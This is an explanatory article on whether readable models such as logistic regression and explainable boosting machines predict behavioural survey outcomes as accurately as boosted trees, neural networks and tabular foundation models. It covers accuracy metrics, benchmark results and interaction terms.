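# Can transparent models match black-box predictors on behavioural survey data?

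## What is being compared, and how is the accuracy gap measured?

Behavioural survey data record what people say they choose, feel or do. Transport planners use such data to predict whether a traveller will take the train or the car, economists to predict how satisfied people are with their lives, and sociologists to predict events like a layoff or an eviction. For decades, researchers mostly used regression models to make these predictions. They adopted machine learning later. In *Choice modelling in the age of machine learning*, van Cranenburgh, Wang and colleagues (2021) searched four journals for studies that applied machine learning to people's choices and found 28, of which 21 dated from 2017 or later.

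A transparent model has a prediction rule that a person can read in full, while a black-box predictor is too complex for anyone to read as a whole. Some writers also call a simple formula a black box if its owner keeps it secret, but here the term refers only to complexity. Anyone who wants a readable rule needs to know how much accuracy they would lose by using one, but systematic evaluations of readable models on tabular data are still scarce, according to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026).

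Researchers disagree about whether making a model transparent reduces its accuracy. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, point out that constraining a model's form leaves fewer models to choose from, which can lower predictive accuracy.

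### The data

A model takes survey answers as a table. In a wellbeing survey, each row is usually a respondent, one column holds the outcome to predict, and the others hold answers about things such as age, income and health. In a travel survey, a row is more often a single choice, so one person may fill several rows, and the columns describe the options (such as the fare and journey time) as well as the traveller.

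Choice data record either choices people made (revealed preference) or answers to hypothetical questions (stated preference). As an example of revealed preference data, *Tackling climate change through energy efficiency* (2008) gives roadside interviews that ask drivers about their route and time of travel. Stated preference surveys typically present several scenarios in a row, with the same few options at different prices and speeds. Muñoz, Hess and colleagues (2026) analyse both kinds of data in *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights into the performance*. Their revealed preference data cover daily trips in West Yorkshire by six modes of travel. One of their stated preference surveys, SwissMetro, asked rail passengers in Switzerland to choose between train, car and a proposed high-speed system, for which no records of past trips could exist.

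The weakness of stated data is hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would choose and what they do choose. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) cites encouraging evidence that carefully designed questions predict actual choices, though worries about systematic bias remain. Either way, a model's score on a stated preference survey measures how well it predicts answers. The type of data may also affect the size of the accuracy gap. Van Cranenburgh and colleagues expect flexible models to gain little on stated choices, because the analyst controls the scenarios and supplies only a handful of variables, leaving few hidden patterns to find.

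Panel surveys question the same people repeatedly over the years. The Dutch LISS panel, for example, has about 8,000 members in 5,000 households drawn from the population register. It is one of the sources for *It's complicated* (2026), a study of preferences in singles and couples. Attitude surveys ask for opinions and feelings, often on a numbered scale, and may go to a new sample each time. The categories overlap, since many panels include attitude questions. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) predicts life satisfaction from two panels, the German Socio-Economic Panel and the UK Household Longitudinal Study, and from the American Gallup Daily Poll.

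### The models

The oldest transparent model is linear regression, which multiplies each predictor by a weight and adds up the results. A logit model puts the same kind of sum through a curve that turns it into a probability. With more than two options, researchers usually choose the multinomial logit. It gives each option *i* a utility *V*, a weighted sum of its attributes, and sets

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ).

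If the car's utility is 1 and the train's is 0, the model predicts that a traveller will choose the car with a probability of 2.72/3.72, or 73%. Dividing the weight on time by the weight on cost gives how much a traveller would pay to save a minute.

An additive model replaces each weight with a curve, called a shape function. The effect of age on life satisfaction, for example, can fall and then rise, but the prediction is still a sum with one term per predictor. The best-known modern version, the explainable boosting machine, builds its curves from many small decision trees. A single decision tree is a series of yes/no questions that ends in a prediction, and a rule list is a series of if-then statements that a reader checks in order until one applies.

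These models are readable only when they are small, so the method alone does not determine whether a model is transparent. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, note that a linear regression with hundreds of predictors and complex interaction terms is hardly interpretable, and the same is true of a deep tree.

Gradient-boosted trees are the usual black-box predictor for tabular data. The algorithm fits a small decision tree, fits another to the remaining errors, and repeats this, often for hundreds of rounds. XGBoost is a widely used implementation. A reader can follow each tree but not the sum of all of them. A neural network passes the input variables through layers of weighted sums, with a nonlinear step after each layer, and its individual weights have no meaning that a reader could check.

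Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, are the newest kind. Developers pretrain a neural network on many tables. For a new table, the network takes the training rows as context and predicts the remaining rows without a separate round of fitting. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents variants of TabICL that let a user see how much weight each training row had in a prediction. On 55 datasets, their accuracy came within 0.12 percentage points of that of a comparable version without this feature. A large neural network still produces the weights, so these models count as black-box predictors here.

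### Readable models and explained models

Many researchers keep the black box and explain it afterwards. Murdoch and colleagues call this post hoc interpretability, and distinguish it from model-based interpretability, where the model itself is simple enough to read. One common post hoc technique is to shuffle the values in a column and measure how much worse the predictions become. Another is to train a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box's output.

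Importance charts and surrogate trees don't change a black box's predictions, so they don't affect its predictive accuracy. They can still describe the model inaccurately. Murdoch and colleagues use the term descriptive accuracy for how well an interpretation captures what a model has learned. Rudin objects that a surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time misdescribes it the other 10%. Boosted trees with an importance chart therefore count as a black box in any comparison. A surrogate tree would count as a transparent model only if it replaced the original, and its own predictions would then have to be tested.

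### Scores on held-out data

A flexible model can come close to memorising the rows it trained on, so researchers set some rows aside and use them only for scoring. These rows are called held-out data, or the test set. Researchers often also reserve part of the training data for tuning, which means choosing settings such as the depth of a decision tree.

Muñoz and colleagues fitted eight models to a stated preference survey about Covid vaccines, using 80% of the sample for training and 20% for testing. They split the sample by person so that no respondent's answers appeared in both sets. They scored each model by its log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the options people chose, where closer to zero is better. XGBoost's score was 33% better than the multinomial logit's on the training data (-8,955 against -13,322) and 3% better on the test data (-3,364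 against -3,468).

Accuracy, which choice modellers call the hit rate, is the share of held-out cases that a model classifies correctly. It is easy to understand but can mislead badly when one outcome is rare. The Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how the lives of American families would turn out, included eviction among its outcomes, and about 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted. A model that predicts no evictions would be about 94% accurate. A second model might flag 50 families out of 1,000, including 20 of the 60 who face eviction. It would make 30 false alarms and miss 40 families, so its accuracy would be 93%, lower than that of the first model, which identifies none of the families facing eviction.

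F1 corrects for that. It combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct (20 of 50), with sensitivity, the share of real cases that the model flags (20 of 60):

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

The second model scores 0.36. The first flags nobody, finds none of the evictions and gets zero.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks cases. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model whose probabilities are all far too high can still have an excellent AUC.

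Log-loss assesses the probabilities themselves. It is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what happened, or in other words the log-likelihood with its sign reversed, divided by the number of cases. Take two models that predict a yes/no answer and are right about the same 80 people in 100. One always gives its preferred answer a probability of 80%, the other 99%. Their accuracy is identical. The log-loss of the cautious model is

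-(0.8 × ln 0.80 + 0.2 × ln 0.20) = 0.50,

and that of the overconfident one is

-(0.8 × ln 0.99 + 0.2 × ln 0.01) = 0.93.

The overconfident model is right four times in five, but on this measure it does worse than a model that always answers 50%, which would score 0.69.

Real models can also have almost the same accuracy but different log-likelihoods. On the SwissMetro test set, Muñoz and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.604 for Scobit, a variant of the logit, and 0.605 for XGBoost. Their accuracy is the average probability given to the chosen option, which differs from the hit rate. The log-likelihoods are -1,245 and -1,156, which over roughly 1,840 test choices give a log-loss of about 0.68 for Scobit and 0.63 for XGBoost. Because the average probabilities are almost equal, this difference must come from how the probabilities are spread: Scobit more often gave a very low probability to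 the option the traveller chose.

For outcomes on a scale, such as life satisfaction from 0 to 10, the usual score is R-squared, which is one minus the model's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect model scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and a model that does worse than that on held-out data can score below 0. Some researchers also compute a version for yes/no outcomes, but *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* warns that these values are hard to compare between outcomes that occur at different rates, such as layoffs (21%) and evictions (6%).

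### The like-for-like gap

The like-for-like gap is the difference in held-out performance between transparent and black-box models given the same predictors, the same training data and comparable tuning. Many published comparisons don't meet these conditions, so they can overstate or understate the gap.

A weak benchmark makes the gap look too large. Most of the studies that van Cranenburgh and colleagues reviewed compared machine learning with the plain multinomial logit, although choice modellers had long since adopted the mixed logit. The mixed logit allows people to differ in their tastes and usually fits considerably better. The reviewers concluded that the true gain from machine learning was unclear. Rudin similarly criticises comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

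Giving the models different predictor variables distorts the comparison more. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams competed, and the best entries often combined complex methods with thousands of variables. The benchmark was a linear or logistic regression with four variables. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that the best entries were only slightly better than this benchmark. Even if they had been far better, that comparison alone could not have shown whether the gain came from the information in the extra variables or from the flexibility of methods such as boosting and neural networks. Separating the two takes at least four models: a simple and a flexible one using the short list of variables, and the same pair using the long list.

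Oparina and colleagues ran that design. These are their test-set R-squared values for life satisfaction in the German panel:

| Model | Standard variables | All available variables |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.103 | 0.284 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.133 | 0.318 |

With the same variables, the regression and the boosted trees differ by about 0.03 in both columns. The gap between the small regression and the large boosted model is 0.215, but about 0.18 of that comes from the extra variables rather than from machine learning. Those variables improve the regression almost as much as they improve the boosted trees. This split is approximate because the first column averages the years 2010 to 2018 and the second uses 2013 alone.

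A gap can also be usefully expressed as a proportion. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes a scale that runs from a naive guess to a flexible algorithm, which stands in for the best achievable prediction. On that scale, the German regression covers 77% of the distance with the standard variables and 89% with all the variables. The top of the scale is provisional, since a flexible algorithm might do better with more data.

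### How large a gap could be luck?

A test set is a sample, so a different one would have given a different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for this sampling error in tests of language models, and they apply equally to surveys. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 80% on 400 held-out cases, the standard error is 2 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 4 points either way.

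The margin of error on an accuracy gap is smaller when both models are tested on the same cases, because only cases that exactly one model gets right affect the difference. Suppose 40 of the 400 cases, or 10%, are of this kind. For two models of nearly equal accuracy, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.10/400), or 1.6 points, and the margin is about 3 points. If the black box is right on 24 of those 40 cases and the transparent model on the other 16, the black box leads by 2 points, with an interval from roughly -1 to +5. Ignoring the pairing and combining the two models' separate standard errors would give a margin of 5.5 points. Even with pairing, cutting the margin to one point would take about 3,800 held-out cases.

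These margins can be too narrow when each person answers several questions or when the test set is small. Ten choices by one person carry less information than ten choices by ten people, so the standard error has to account for the grouping. In one of Miller's examples, a reading test with many questions on each passage, this adjustment tripled the standard error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the usual normal approximation breaks down with fewer than a few hundred cases, and recommends a Bayesian method for paired comparisons.

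The formulas also treat the trained models as fixed. Training on a different sample of respondents would have produced different weights and trees, and perhaps a different most accurate model. Researchers can check this by repeating the training and testing on new splits of the data. Oparina and colleagues trained their models on the standard variables separately for each year from 2010 to 2018, and reported the average gap and how much it varied from year to year.

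## How close do additive models come to boosted trees and neural networks on ordinary tables?

In a benchmark of 51 general datasets, boosted trees beat the best-known additive model, the explainable boosting machine, on about four in five. On yes/no outcomes, they usually won by only a few thousandths of AUC.

### The additive form

An additive model predicts an outcome *y* from *k* predictors with the equation

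g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ).

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant, and each *f* is the shape function of one predictor. The link function *g* puts the expected outcome on a scale where the predictors' contributions can be added. For life satisfaction scored from 0 to 10, *g* can leave the value unchanged. For a yes/no outcome, *g* is usually the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which turns a probability p into log-odds that can take any value. If every shape function is a straight line, the equation becomes an ordinary linear or logistic regression.

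Statisticians have fitted additive models since the 1980s, mostly with splines, which are smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces. In these models, the effect of one predictor can't depend on another, so unemployment must shift the log-odds by the same amount at age 25 as at 60. Adding interaction terms relaxes that restriction.

### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

Lou, Caruana and colleagues described the core of the explainable boosting machine (EBM) in 2013, and Nori and colleagues released it in 2019 in the InterpretML software package. The EBM works like gradient-boosted trees, except that each tree that builds a shape function can use only one predictor.

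The algorithm first divides each numeric predictor into bins. It might split age into a few dozen intervals with roughly equal numbers of respondents, while employment status keeps one bin per category. The model then uses only the bin each respondent falls into for each predictor.

All the curves start flat at zero. The algorithm takes one predictor, say age, and computes the residuals, which are the differences between the actual outcomes and the current predictions. It fits a small decision tree to these residuals, often with two or three leaves, that can split only on age. It then multiplies the tree's output by a small number called the learning rate and adds the result to the age curve. Suppose respondents under 30 are on average 0.5 points more satisfied than the model currently predicts, and everyone else is on average 0.1 points less satisfied. With a learning rate of 0.01, this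 step raises the curve by 0.005 for ages under 30 and lowers it by 0.001 for the rest.

The algorithm then updates the residuals and does the same for income, then for health, and so on through every predictor. It then returns to age and can repeat the cycle for thousands of rounds. Because the steps are small and the algorithm returns to each predictor often, the order of the predictors makes little difference, even when some are correlated, as income and education are. With large steps, whichever of those two came first would absorb most of the effect they share.

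Training stops when predictions on a separate validation set no longer improve. The algorithm can then look for pairs of predictors that interact and add a term for each pair. It also repeats the procedure on different random subsets of the training rows and averages the resulting curves (bagging). Averaging smooths out bumps that depend on a few respondents, and the differences between runs provide error bars for each curve.

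Training an EBM produces thousands of trees, but readers don't need to inspect them. Each tree for age assigns a number to every age bin, so the software can add these numbers and store one total per bin. The shape function for age is then a lookup table, which a reader can plot as a curve.

To predict one person's outcome, the model looks up one number per predictor and adds them. Here is an invented example for whether a respondent is very satisfied with life:

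| Term | Respondent's answer | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −0.40 |
| Age | 46 | −0.25 |
| Household income | €3,800 a month | +0.30 |
| Health | Good | +0.55 |
| Employment | Unemployed | −0.90 |
| **Total** | | **−0.70** |

The probability is 1/(1 + e^0.70), or 33%. If the table gives employed people +0.10, an otherwise identical respondent with a job has a total of +0.30 and a probability of 57%. These contributions are the model's full and exact calculation. But they describe its predictions, not causes, so finding this respondent a job might change their satisfaction by more or less than the table implies.

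### Neural additive models

A neural additive model has the same form but learns each shape function with a small neural network. Each network takes one predictor and outputs one number, and the model adds the outputs. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues introduced the method in *Neural Additive Models* (2021). Training adjusts all the networks together, whereas an EBM updates one shape function at a time.

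Each network has one input and one output, so its curve describes it fully, and a reader can plot the curve and look up any value without interpreting the network's unreadable weights. These curves are often smoother than those of an EBM, which move in steps from bin to bin, but an EBM can more easily represent a sudden jump, for example at the retirement age. Agarwal and colleagues found their models about as accurate as existing additive models, so choosing between the two methods probably matters less than choosing between an additive model and an unrestricted one.

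### The TabArena benchmark

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared an EBM with boosted trees, neural networks and linear models under the same conditions. The researchers checked 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks by hand and removed duplicates, artificial data, tables derived from images and datasets whose columns leaked the answer. Of the 119 datasets that passed all the other checks, they excluded 68 because a random split did not suit the original task. The remaining 51 have about 500 to 100,000 training rows.

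The researchers ran each tunable model with its default settings and 200 random configurations. They scored every configuration by eight-fold cross-validation within the training data, training on seven eighths of the rows, validating on the remaining eighth, and repeating until each eighth had been used for validation. For each model, they reported results on held-out rows for the default, the best single configuration, and an ensemble, which is a weighted average of several configurations' predictions. They used up to 30 different train-test splits for the smaller datasets.

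This design meets the conditions for a like-for-like comparison, though it may slightly favour the EBM. The EBM's developers supplied its tuning ranges, and a few of its training runs continued past the one-hour limit, which Erickson and colleagues say improved its results.

The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, a system from chess. For every pair of models, the researchers count which one had the lower error on each dataset, and convert these wins and losses into a rating. The default random forest, an average of many independently grown trees, has a fixed rating of 1000. These are the ratings of the tuned and ensembled models in the first version of the paper:

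| Model | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 8.3% |
| EBM | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 919 | 30.6% |

A later revision raised the linear models to 967 and changed the other three ratings by no more than six points.

If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its expected win rate against it is

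1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

LightGBM leads the EBM by 240 points, so it should win on about 80% of datasets. To the precision that Erickson and colleagues report, LightGBM did better on 37 of the 51 datasets, the EBM did better on eight, and they tied on six. Counting each tie as half a win gives LightGBM 78%, close to the predicted share.

Elo ignores the size of a win, but improvability takes it into account. On each dataset, it is the percentage by which the best model's error is lower than the error of the model in question:

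(error − best error) / error × 100%.

The leaderboard shows the average improvability over all datasets. The error is one minus the AUC for yes/no outcomes, log-loss for outcomes with three or more categories, and the root mean squared error (RMSE) for numeric outcomes. Suppose the best model on a dataset has an AUC of 0.900, so its error is 0.100. A model with an improvability of 14.4% would have an error of 0.100/(1 − 0.144), or 0.117, and an AUC of 0.883. LightGBM's 8.3% would correspond to an AUC of 0.891, and the linear model's 30.6% to 0.856.

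### Where the gap is large and where it is tiny

The averages combine two very different groups of datasets. On the 30 with a yes/no outcome, LightGBM's median lead over the EBM is 0.002 in AUC, which means it ranks about two more pairs of cases in a thousand correctly. The two models are within 0.01 of each other on 27 of the 30 datasets, and the EBM is ahead on six.

The EBM's lead over logistic regression on the same 30 datasets is larger, with a median of about 0.015. So most of the improvement from logistic regression to boosted trees came from curves and pairwise terms that a person can still inspect, as long as there are not too many.

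Predicting numbers was harder for the EBM. On the 13 datasets with a numeric outcome, its median RMSE was 10% higher than LightGBM's. Its RMSE was 33% higher for the noise of an aircraft wing section, 25% higher for a property of protein structures and 23% higher for house prices in Miami. These outcomes probably depend on combinations of predictors that a sum of curves and a limited number of pairs can't capture. The wing's noise, for example, depends jointly on the sound's frequency, the airspeed and the wing's angle. The EBM did better than LightGBM on only one of the 13 datasets, where the outcome was a person's healthcare costs, and the difference was slight.

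Among the yes/no datasets are several about what people do or think. The table gives the AUC of the tuned and ensembled models:

| Outcome | Logistic regression | EBM | LightGBM | RealMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness club member attends a class | 0.818 | 0.812 | 0.814 | 0.816 |
| Data scientist is looking for a new job | 0.796 | 0.801 | 0.804 | 0.803 |
| Client accepts a bank's offer | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.766 | 0.765 |
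| Customer cancels a phone contract | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.920 | 0.927 |
| Airline passenger is satisfied | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Driver would accept a coupon | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.845 | 0.849 |

For the first four outcomes, the difference between the EBM and the black boxes is negligible. For gym attendance, even the logistic regression does as well as any other model in the table. For phone contracts, curves and pairwise interactions give the EBM a gain of 0.108 over the logistic regression, while RealMLP gains only another 0.003.

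On the airline survey, the size of the gap between the EBM and LightGBM depends heavily on the measure. The EBM's AUC is only 0.009 lower, a small absolute difference because both models are almost perfect. But its error is 0.014 and LightGBM's is 0.005, so the EBM makes nearly three times as many ranking mistakes, and the gap is very large when measured by improvability.

The coupon data have the widest gap of the 30, and they resemble a stated preference survey. People read descriptions of driving situations online and said whether they would accept a coupon for a nearby business. Each respondent judged several situations, and TabArena splits rows at random, so answers from the same person can appear in both the training and the test data. A flexible model can partly identify a respondent from an unusual combination of age, occupation, income and habits. Some of the 0.038 gap may therefore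 come from the way the data were split, and measuring how much would require a split by person.

Few of the other datasets are surveys. Erickson and colleagues excluded survey data not intended for prediction, which would rule out most social science panels. Their results are good evidence about additive models in general, but only indirect evidence about how they perform on behavioural surveys.

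### Tuning and ensembling create most of the difference in rank

With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM were practically level:

| Version | EBM Elo | LightGBM Elo | LightGBM's expected win rate | EBM improvability | LightGBM improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1202 | 1206 | 51% | 16.0% | 13.3% |
| Tuned | 1236 | 1450 | 77% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| Tuned and ensembled | 1292 | 1532 | 80% | 14.4% | 8.3% |

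Tuning and ensembling added 326 points to LightGBM's rating but only 90 to the EBM's, probably because an EBM has less to tune. Its trees are always tiny and it already averages several runs internally, while LightGBM's trees can range from very simple to very complex. An analyst who runs both with default settings would find that they win equally often, and might conclude that the readable model predicts just as well.

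That conclusion would be too strong, because the default EBM had a higher improvability than the default LightGBM, so its losses tended to be larger than its wins. LightGBM's defaults are also not the best available. CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, had a rating of 1432 without any tuning, 140 points above the best EBM, which corresponds to a 69% win rate against it.

Ensembling also makes the EBM harder to read. For a numeric outcome, averaging the curves of several EBMs gives another additive model, but for a yes/no outcome, averaging their probabilities gives a model that isn't exactly additive on the log-odds scale. The tuned version, which is 56 points lower, is therefore the relevant one for readers who want a single set of curves.

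Also, not every EBM in the benchmark was transparent in practice. The tuning ranges allowed almost as many pairwise terms as predictors. That is manageable with 11 columns, but one dataset, on the biological effects of molecules, has 1,777, and nobody could read that many curves, even without the pairwise terms.

### Studies that find little or no trade-off

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about additive models in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*. They tested seven kinds of additive model and seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets, searching extensively for the best settings, with 68,500 model runs in total. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data.

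*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that compared the two types of model on 430 datasets. Neither type was consistently better on RMSE, R-squared or AUC, the most common measures. The neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more predictors.

These findings conflict with TabArena less than they seem to. "No strict trade-off" means that an accurate model need not be a black box, and an EBM that loses by 0.002 on a typical yes/no task is still accurate. A leaderboard ranks models by which one wins, so the same 0.002 counts as a full loss, and repeated losses of that size across datasets produce a large difference in Elo. Both descriptions are correct, but a survey researcher deciding whether to give up a readable model needs to know how much accuracy the readable model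 loses.

The size of the gap also depends on the mix of datasets. Gaps will be small in a collection dominated by yes/no outcomes, such as loan defaults and cancelled contracts, and larger in one with many engineering or housing datasets. A collection of 20 datasets can easily be weighted toward either kind. TabArena's average would be different without its 13 numeric outcomes.

Studies also differ in how much effort went into getting good performance from each model. The review by Doohan and colleagues covers the networks that the original researchers chose to train. Many of those papers omit details of the network's complexity, so it is hard to tell whether a tie reflects a strong additive model or a weak network. TabArena's networks are recent designs, tuned across 200 configurations in settings that their developers helped to choose. RealMLP is rated 1569 with ensembling, 277 points above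 the ensembled EBM, and 1349 without it, 113 points above the tuned EBM.

The validation method can change how models rank. Erickson and colleagues found that using a single validation set instead of cross-validation made every model look worse than it could be, and favoured models with built-in ensembling. An EBM has built-in ensembling, so testing with a single validation set could overstate its performance relative to models without it.

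TabArena did not create new columns from the existing ones, and notes that doing so could improve performance and change the ranking. An analyst who knows the subject can help an additive model by, for example, replacing income and household size with income per person. This might narrow the gap, because a boosted-tree model can already approximate such a ratio from the original columns, while an additive model needs the right pairwise term to do so.

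### Tabular foundation models have raised the bar

Since 2025, the strongest competitors have been tabular foundation models. The version of TabPFN in the original TabArena paper could handle at most 10,000 training rows. On the 20 yes/no datasets within its limits, its tuned ensemble led the EBM by a median of just under 0.005 in AUC. That lead is small, though about twice LightGBM's typical lead over the EBM.

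Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues (2026) report in *TabPFN-3* that their newer model, without any tuning, outperforms every other model on TabArena, including tuned and ensembled ones. It handles up to a million training rows. They pretrained it only on synthetic tables, so its advantage can't come from having seen the benchmark's real data. But it learned from a vast number of those tables what relationships in tables tend to look like, whereas an EBM has to learn each curve from the survey alone. The developers have a stake in the result, and four of them also worked on the original TabArena study.

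TabArena's maintainers update the leaderboard as new models arrive. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the ratings as they stood on 10 June 2026:

| Model | Elo | Expected win rate against the EBM |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (default) | 1673 | 91% |
| RealMLP (tuned and ensembled) | 1513 | 80% |
| LightGBM (tuned and ensembled) | 1433 | 72% |
| EBM (tuned and ensembled) | 1272 | |
| Linear or logistic regression (tuned and ensembled) | 962 | 14% |

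Elo ratings depend on which other models are in the pool, and many strong ones have since joined. LightGBM's rating fell by about 100 points, although its results probably hadn't changed, since its listed training and prediction times are the same as in the paper. The drop in its lead over the EBM from 240 points to 161 therefore doesn't show that additive models are catching up. Comparing ratings from different dates or different leaderboards is risky for the same reason.

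The leading models have changed again since June. In the October 2026 update of *Tabular Models Benchmark*, Kalelioğlu tested 13 models on 19 datasets, and three newer systems, LimiX-2, Kumo-Tabular and TabPFN-3.5, ranked well above TabPFN-3. The benchmark did not include an EBM. Logistic regression scored slightly higher than XGBoost (554 points against 527), whereas in TabArena the tuned and ensembled XGBoost leads the linear models by more than 400 points. A reversal this large shows how much a ranking can depend on the datasets and the training procedure.

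Foundation models are weaker on grouped data, which matters for surveys. In such data, several rows belong to the same person, hospital or country, and the model must predict for groups it has never seen. A travel survey in which each person makes ten choices has this structure if the aim is to predict the choices of new travellers. *TabArena* covers only tasks where a random split is appropriate, so some of the same researchers built a broader benchmark, BeyondArena, with 142 datasets, some of them grouped. *Beyond IID* (2026) reports that the open foundation models it tested lead on small datasets with random splits and remain competitive on data ordered in time, up to 100,000 rows, but that tuned boosted trees and conventional neural networks do better on grouped data.

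*Beyond IID* tested 11 models, but not TabPFN-3 or any EBM, and its only transparent model was linear. The benchmark therefore can't show whether an additive model's small deficit on random splits would grow or shrink when the model predicts the answers of new people.

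## What do interaction terms add?

Two predictors interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Boosted trees and neural networks can represent interactions, but a purely additive model can't. Interactions are therefore probably the main cause of any gap that remains once a transparent model has flexible curves.

An analyst can add terms for chosen pairs of predictors, and a reader can view each term as a small table or heat map. These terms can contribute anything from almost none to all of a model's accuracy, even with only two predictors.

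### When main effects are enough and when they fail

Suppose a survey asks two yes/no questions. The answers are independent, and half the respondents say yes to each. The outcome is the product of the two answers, y = x₁ × x₂, with no noise.

If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the product is 1 only when both answers are yes. A traveller might take the train only if they live near a station and have no car. If yes counts as +1 and no as −1, the product is +1 when the answers match and −1 when they differ. An employee might be content if they want to work from home and do, or if they don't want to and don't. The change of codes changes the outcome, so these are two different prediction problems:

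| First answer | Second answer | Product (0/1) | Best additive prediction | Product (−1/+1) | Best additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | −0.25 | +1 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0.25 | −1 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0.25 | −1 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.75 | +1 | 0 |

In the first problem, the best additive prediction is −0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. It misses every case by 0.25, so its mean squared error is 1/16. The variance of the outcome is 3/16, so main effects alone explain two thirds of it. In the second problem, the outcome averages zero both among people who say yes to the first question and among those who say no, and the same is true of the second question, so the best additive model predicts zero for everyone and explains none of the variance.

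When an interaction strengthens or weakens an effect without reversing it, large main effects remain, and an additive model captures them. The model fails completely only when the effect reverses and the two directions cancel. Exact cancellation is probably rare in surveys, because answers seldom split evenly. If 90% of respondents say yes to each question, main effects explain 78% of the variance in the matching problem. But uneven answers can also reduce the share that main effects explain. In the both-yes problem, that share falls from 67% when answers split evenly to 18% when only 10% of respondents say yes to each question.

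Whether a model needs an interaction term also depends on the scale of the prediction. An additive logit model can give the log-odds of a "both yes" outcome as −15 + 10x₁ + 10x₂. The probability is then 99.3% when both answers are yes and at most 0.7% otherwise, so the model is almost perfect without an interaction term. On the matching problem, the best it can do is predict a 50% probability for everyone. The log-odds scale may be one reason additive models lost less to boosted trees on TabArena's yes/no outcomes than on its numeric ones.

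### Purifying an interaction before reading it

The functional ANOVA decomposition splits any prediction function into a constant, main effects, pair effects and higher-order terms:

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

Without a further rule, the same function can be split into main effects and pair terms in many ways. One model of the both-yes outcome might have no main effects and a pair term that adds 1 when both answers are yes. Another might add 1 for each yes and subtract 1 when at least one answer is yes. The two models make identical predictions, but a reader would conclude from the first that neither answer matters alone and from the second that each matters a great deal. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) show in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that this ambiguity affects additive models with interactions in general.

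Their remedy is to require every row and every column of a pair's table to average zero, weighted by the number of people in each cell. Anything that one predictor could contribute alone must then be included in that predictor's own curve, its main effect. The algorithm subtracts each row's average from the row and adds it to the matching main effect, does the same for the columns, and repeats until all the averages are zero. This doesn't change the model's predictions.

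For the both-yes outcome, purification leaves a constant of 0.25, a main effect of ±0.25 for each answer, and a pair term of +0.25 when the answers match and −0.25 when they differ. This pair term is the matching problem scaled down to a quarter of its size. The two main effects and the pair term each have a variance of 1/16, so the true interaction accounts for one third of the total variance.

Lengerich and colleagues found that, in a model of Californian house prices, the unpurified surface for latitude and longitude wrongly placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed the error. An EBM reduces this problem by fitting the curves before the pairs, but in their tests some main effects still ended up in the pair terms.

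The purified terms depend on the distribution of the data. When Lengerich and colleagues analysed models of criminal reoffending, changing the assumed distribution altered the size of main effects and occasionally their sign. Many surveys oversample some groups, so an analyst who wants curves that describe the population should purify with the survey's sampling weights.

### Choosing the pairs

A survey with 40 predictors has 780 possible pairs, far too many to include or read. The usual way to choose among them is FAST, a ranking method that Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*.

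FAST searches for interactions in the residuals of a finished additive model. For each pair of predictors, it cuts both at one point, which divides the respondents into four groups, and uses each group's average residual as the prediction. It tries all combinations of cut points, keeps the one with the smallest squared error, and ranks the pairs by that error, smallest first. The model then fits terms for the top pairs to the residuals and leaves the original curves fixed. In the matching problem, one cut per predictor produces groups with residuals of +1, −1, −1 and +1, so FAST would find the interaction even though neither main effect reveals it.

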